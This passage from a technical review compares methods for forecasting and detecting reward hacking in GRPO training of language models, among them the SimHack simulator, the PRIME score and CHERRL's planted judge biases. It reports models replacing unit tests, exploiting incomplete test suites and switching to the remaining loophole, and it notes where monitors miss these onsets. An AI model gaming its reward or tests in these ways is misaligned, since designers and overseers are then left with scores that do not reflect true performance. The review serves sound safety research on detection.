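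A hack that the proxy rewards should spread in much the same way. In a run of 200 steps, with 16 groups of 16 outputs per step, a hack that starts at 0.07% of outputs and always succeeds would win in about 35 groups even if it never became more common. This count can be used to forecast whether a rare behaviour will take over, but not when.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts how a behaviour's frequency will change from how common it is before reinforcement learning, its average GRPO score (its advantage under the reward), and one constant for the training recipe. A behaviour becomes more common if its average score is positive, dies out if the score is negative, and stays about as common if the score is near zero. The equation predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using the same constant and only measurements from before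 training.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to forecasting the effect of a proxy weight, because a designer could rescore the same sample of outputs at each weight. But a behaviour's advantage changes as the model learns. In Wu and Tang's experiments, hacking receded and then returned, which a forecast that assumed a constant advantage would miss.

### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that updates these advantages as training proceeds. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an output will be correct, a hack or something else, and does not simulate the model's parameters.

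The starting probabilities come from sampling the untrained model, 1,024 times per problem in the main experiments. Each simulated step selects the problems that the real recipe would use and draws the right number of outcomes for each. It rewards those outcomes, standardises the rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities.

The update works on log-odds relative to the "something else" category:

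log-odds of a hack = starting log-odds + Δ

change in Δ = learning rate × (A × Δ + b)

Correct answers have their own Δ. Both A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn, but A speeds up or slows down a shift that has already begun, while b can start a new one. The full version also smooths the changes over several steps. For example, if a problem starts with 20% correct answers, 0.1% hacks and 79.9% other outputs, and Δ reaches 1 for correct answers and 6 for hacks, the probabilities become 31% for correct answers, 23% for hacks and 46% for other outputs.

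Outcomes on one problem also affect the others. SimHack learns two sets of numbers for each problem, one for how strongly that problem's outcomes influence other problems and one for how strongly the problem responds to theirs. A successful hack on one problem can therefore make hacks more likely on hundreds of others, including problems the starting model never hacked.

Deng and colleagues fit these numbers by choosing the values that make the outcomes observed in a few real runs most likely. They then hold those values constant, switch to the recipe they want to forecast, and simulate it many times. Because the draws are random, the simulations give a range of onset steps instead of a single one.

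### How accurate the simulations are

Deng and colleagues spent about 9,000 GPU-hours collecting 325 real runs under 33 recipes. All the runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 runs the loophole let the model replace the tests, and in the other 20 the model could pass by fitting only the examples shown in the prompt. They define onset as a hack rate of 50%, but they count as hacks some failed attempts and some correct programs that came with weakened tests, so the onset does not directly measure lost true return.

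The main test used SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model with the same problem order, to forecast the onset step for eight recipes on the 4B model. Each recipe also had ten real runs, which were repeatedly split into two sets of five. One set was used to measure the true median onset and the other served as a rival forecast.

| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
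|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 outputs per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 outputs per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better. Its forecast order had a correlation of 0.85 with the observed order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

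The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never reached 50% at the lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such runs to the last training step, so any forecast of no onset has zero error. Excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The comparison with real runs is also less impressive than it looks. When ten runs are split in half, a late median in one half usually means an early median in the other, so the two medians differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the median of all ten. A forecaster who knew the ten-run median exactly would have an error of roughly 12% on this test. SimHack's 11.3% is about as good, so it seems to have little error beyond the randomness of the runs themselves. But a designer who could do ten real runs would probably forecast the onset step as well as SimHack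 does.

A cautious designer needs to know when the earliest runs will start hacking, but SimHack forecasts this only slightly better than five real runs do. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of the step by which one run in five has reached onset, penalising forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as ones that were too early. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs, and it did worse than them on three of the recipes.

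The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model at 49 GPU-hours each. That total excludes sampling the starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems. The sample contains about a million outputs, roughly 20 times as many as an average 4B run generates. But generating outputs takes less compute than training on them, and the same sample can be used for every recipe that starts from that model.

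### Using the forecasts to choose a recipe

SimHack reproduced the two effects described earlier: hacking can begin sooner with more outputs per problem or when easy problems come first. The first effect arises partly because onset is measured in steps, and each step contains more outputs. With 16 problems per step, going from 16 to 64 outputs per problem raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024. If a hack occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the chance of seeing at least one in a step rises from 23% to 64%. But if the run with 64 outputs per problem starts hacking in half as many steps as the run with 16, it has still produced twice as many outputs by then.

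Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most-hacked first and most-hacked last. Models trained on the selected orders also wrote a relative 4.7% more correct programs without hacks before the onset. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

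This is strong evidence that order matters, but it does not show how much the simulator contributed and how much the people who designed the orders did. Real runs on some of the hand-designed orders that SimHack ranked poorly would separate the two contributions.

All of these forecasts concern one pool of programming problems. The fitted numbers are specific to individual problems, so a designer with new problems would need new reference runs. For the second loophole, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to five small runs and compared its forecast with five larger runs in the same order. They therefore tested transfer between model sizes but not between loopholes.

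The reward formula also stayed fixed, at the values Wu and Tang used. A successful hack and a correct program earned the same reward, so the results don't show how the onset moves with the proxy weight. In principle, a designer could use SimHack to forecast this by lowering the hack's reward and simulating again, because rewards enter only through the standardised scores. The simulation would then include the cancellation that Li and colleagues found in groups without a correct answer. It is not known whether the fitted numbers would still hold at a different weight.

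### Asking the model about the loophole

During training, a designer can also look for warning signs in the model. Pan and colleagues' comparisons with a trusted policy gave mixed results, as described earlier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers other signals, such as outputs that fall far from the usual clusters in the reward model's internal representation.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model can explain a loophole before exploiting it often. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. This proxy was the entire reward, so w was 1. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same faulty programs, which all passed the incomplete tests. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The PRIME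 score is the share of programs for which judge models rated all three answers at least 4 out of 5.

The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before onset (a hack rate of 25%) at step 164. Higher scores meant that onset was closer. At a score of 0.55 it was within about 20 steps, while at 0.15 it was more than 60 steps away.

The score also provided information that the current hack rate did not. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by score and current hack rate, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later.

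| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than a model that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, though, so 200 checkpoints are weaker evidence than 200 separate runs. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and it comes from the same runs whose onset it anticipates. A fairer test would fix the threshold before applying it to new runs.

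A warning forty steps ahead may also come too late. True return peaked near step 100, over 20 steps before the score passed 0.35, and had been falling since. Stopping training there would avoid most of the hacking but still miss the peak.

Signals in the model's activations appeared a few steps earlier than the corresponding answers. However, Beigi and colleagues found the relevant directions in the activations using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had taken hold, and a designer at step 100 would not have had that checkpoint.

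The closest thing to a false-alarm test came at step 180, when Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout even though the model had almost stopped hacking. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, the hack rate climbed back to 25% in only 22 steps. The score therefore seems to measure whether the model could exploit the proxy if the reward allowed it, which makes it useful as a warning against reusing the flawed tests but a poor estimate of current hacking.

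The lead also shrank in three other branches, where Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes and the model switched to the one that remained. The model became better at explaining that loophole only 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more.

### Onset across six planted biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a set of experiments with a known flaw in the judge. One judge model scores each answer for quality, and a second adds a bonus of α if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. If the quality score is treated as the true reward and the feature as the proxy, the training reward has the form "true + λ × proxy", with λ = α.

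The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings with α at 0.5, which gives the proxy a weight of one third, and hacking appeared in six of them. Each onset step below is the most common result across the 12 threshold pairs described earlier, and the range in brackets covers all 12.

| Rewarded feature and task | Onset step | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Best detector's estimate | Reasoning monitor's estimate |
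|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, health | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | missed |
| Certain words, health | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | missed |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success, so training on quality alone would already make it more common. Features with higher ratios generally took over sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The ratio uses only the first 60 steps, so it could give hundreds of steps of warning for the slowest features but only 8 for the fastest. This pattern comes from six runs and has not yet been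 tested as a forecast.

The researchers think the model didn't hack the reward in the other two settings because the features were too rare for it to discover in time. This agrees with the earlier evidence on rarity and suggests that a forecast would need the feature's frequency as well as the odds ratio.

They also varied α in two settings, which makes this one of the few studies that vary the proxy weight itself.

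| α | Proxy weight | Certain words, health: onset | Certain words, health: 20% use | Format, instructions: onset | Format, instructions: 20% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 133 | 139 | 316 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 91 | 93 | 301 | 171 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 70 | 80 | 262 | 169 |

The "20% use" columns give the step at which the feature first appeared in 20% of high-scoring answers. In the health setting, going from the highest weight to the lowest delayed both onset and 20% use by about 60 steps. In the format setting, the onset moved by 54 steps, but the feature spread at almost the same speed at every weight, reaching 30% at step 311 or 312 in all three runs.

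The definition of onset probably explains the difference, because it requires a minimum gap between the two rewards. That gap equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.1 requires a third of answers to have the feature when α is 0.3, but only a tenth when α is 1. A threshold on the gap can make hacking appear to start earlier at a higher weight even if the model's behaviour is the same. The researchers suggest that the format spread slowly because it was hard to produce. The model produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

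### Finding the onset in a training log

The last two columns of the first CHERRL table come from a test in which each detector had to find the onset in a completed training log with the quality scores removed. The best detector, a language-model agent that could compare steps and run its own analyses, was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, in which the onset itself was uncertain by 142 steps.

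Simpler methods were less reliable. A monitor that read the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six onsets and placed one of the others 146 steps too early. Giving it the proxy scores did not help. One general-purpose coding agent placed the self-praise onset in the health task at step 158, about 300 steps too early, apparently because it mistook longer answers for the start of hacking.

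These detectors used data from the whole run, including the late steps where the hack was obvious, so the test does not show that they could have raised an alarm in time. The test also included only the six runs in which hacking occurred. Including the two runs without hacking would have shown how often the detectors falsely reported an onset.

### Comparing training and held-out rewards

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a test that needs no knowledge of the hack. They model average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring with strong friction, which gives the curve

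R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

where R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. Reward rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward for three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

To look for hacking, they compare how quickly the training reward and the reward on held-out problems approach their plateaus. If the remaining distance halves every 50 steps in training but every 100 steps on held-out problems, the ratio of the held-out rate to the training rate is 0.5. They interpret a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio falling towards 0 as a sign of hacking, but the method has no threshold for onset. With groups of 4 outputs, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the three models. With groups of 16, the ratios were closer to 1.

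These low ratios are doubtful evidence of reward hacking. The training reward checked answers against the correct solution, so there was no separate proxy and no planted loophole. A lag on held-out problems could instead mean that the model learned its training problems faster than it learned mathematics in general. The held-out curves for groups of 4 also fitted the formula poorly, partly because Ghosh and colleagues evaluated the models only every 100 steps.

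One of the runs that the test flagged for reward hacking also improved on new problems. When trained with groups of 4, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat raised its first-attempt accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the training task, from 25.6% to 40.3%. With groups of 16, which appeared less prone to hacking on the test, it reached only 30.8%. The flag therefore looks like a false alarm, although this evidence comes from one model and two seeds.

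The method does not provide a forecast either, because it needs the plateaus, which Ghosh and colleagues estimated from complete runs. The ratio also becomes meaningless late in training, as the training rate approaches zero. A designer who applied the method to a flawed proxy would need true rewards for the held-out problems, because a hack that works on every problem would raise the proxy score as quickly on held-out problems as on training problems.

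### How the methods compare

| Method | What it predicts | Data needed | Lead | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group count (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | Whether a rare action takes over | Starting frequency and planned number of groups | Before training | Same count across many settings, but a shifting threshold |
| Average advantage (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | Whether a behaviour grows or shrinks | Scored outputs from the starting model | Before training | Different reward functions |
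| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Range of steps at which half of outputs hack | Ten small runs and a large starting sample | Before training | Eight recipes on a larger model, with the same problems |
| PRIME score (Beigi and colleagues) | Hack rate over the next 20 to 60 steps | Answers about faulty programs at each checkpoint | About 40 steps | None for the 0.35 threshold |
| Odds ratio (CHERRL) | Order in which features take over | Quality scores from the first 60 steps | 8 to 418 steps | None |
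| Log-reading agent (CHERRL) | Past onset step | Complete training log | None | Six hacked runs, with quality scores hidden |
| Saturation ratio (Ghosh and colleagues) | Lag between training and held-out reward | Both reward curves up to their plateaus | None | New mathematics problems, but no planted hack |

The leads in the table also depend on each study's onset threshold. A 40-step lead measured against a 25% threshold would be longer if measured against a 50% threshold in the same run.

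For methods used during training, the largest gap in the evidence is how often they raise false alarms. Suppose reward hacking would occur in 10 of 100 runs, and an alarm goes off in all 10 but also in 20% of the other 90. There would be 10 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so a designer who stopped training at every alarm would usually be stopping a healthy run.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, do count false alarms, but for detecting hacks in individual responses, not for forecasting onset. They built a monitor from the internal activations of a model that hardly ever hacked, using examples written by another model. They applied it unchanged to a version of the model that had learned to hack over 360 steps of training. Out of 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one labelled as a hack and 14 that were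 not. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to an exploit, so they may have been early signs of hacking rather than false alarms.

Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest responses would produce about 500 false alarms in a run with 50,000 honest responses. A designer would therefore have to base the alarm on the share of responses flagged and choose the threshold using runs that never hack. These could include the two CHERRL settings without hacking, and the runs at SimHack's lower learning rate if they did stay below 50%.
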